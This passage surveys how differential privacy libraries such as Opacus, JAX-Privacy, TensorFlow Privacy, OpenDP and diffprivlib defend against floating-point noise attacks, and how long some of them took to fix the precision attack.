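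The main libraries differ in how well they protect against attacks that exploit floating-point arithmetic. Opacus has a secure mode that users must switch on, which its *Privacy Engine* documentation says "prevents certain floating-point arithmetic-based attacks". NHS England's *Opacus' secure mode* explains that this mode combines four Gaussian draws into each noise value, which makes the calculation harder to reverse. Kalinin and Pagh call this a heuristic without a formal guarantee, and it was slightly slower than their method. Google DeepMind's JAX-Privacy includes the discrete Gaussian, and this is the version they timed. As far as they know, TensorFlow Privacy has only an approximate discrete Gaussian and doesn't use secure random numbers for its noise.

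Fixes have also been slow to reach libraries for private statistics. More than a year after Haney and colleagues reported the precision attack, Desfontaines (2023) listed OpenDP as fixed, SmartNoise Core as abandoned without a fix, and diffprivlib as fixed only for Laplace noise, through an optional snapping mechanism.
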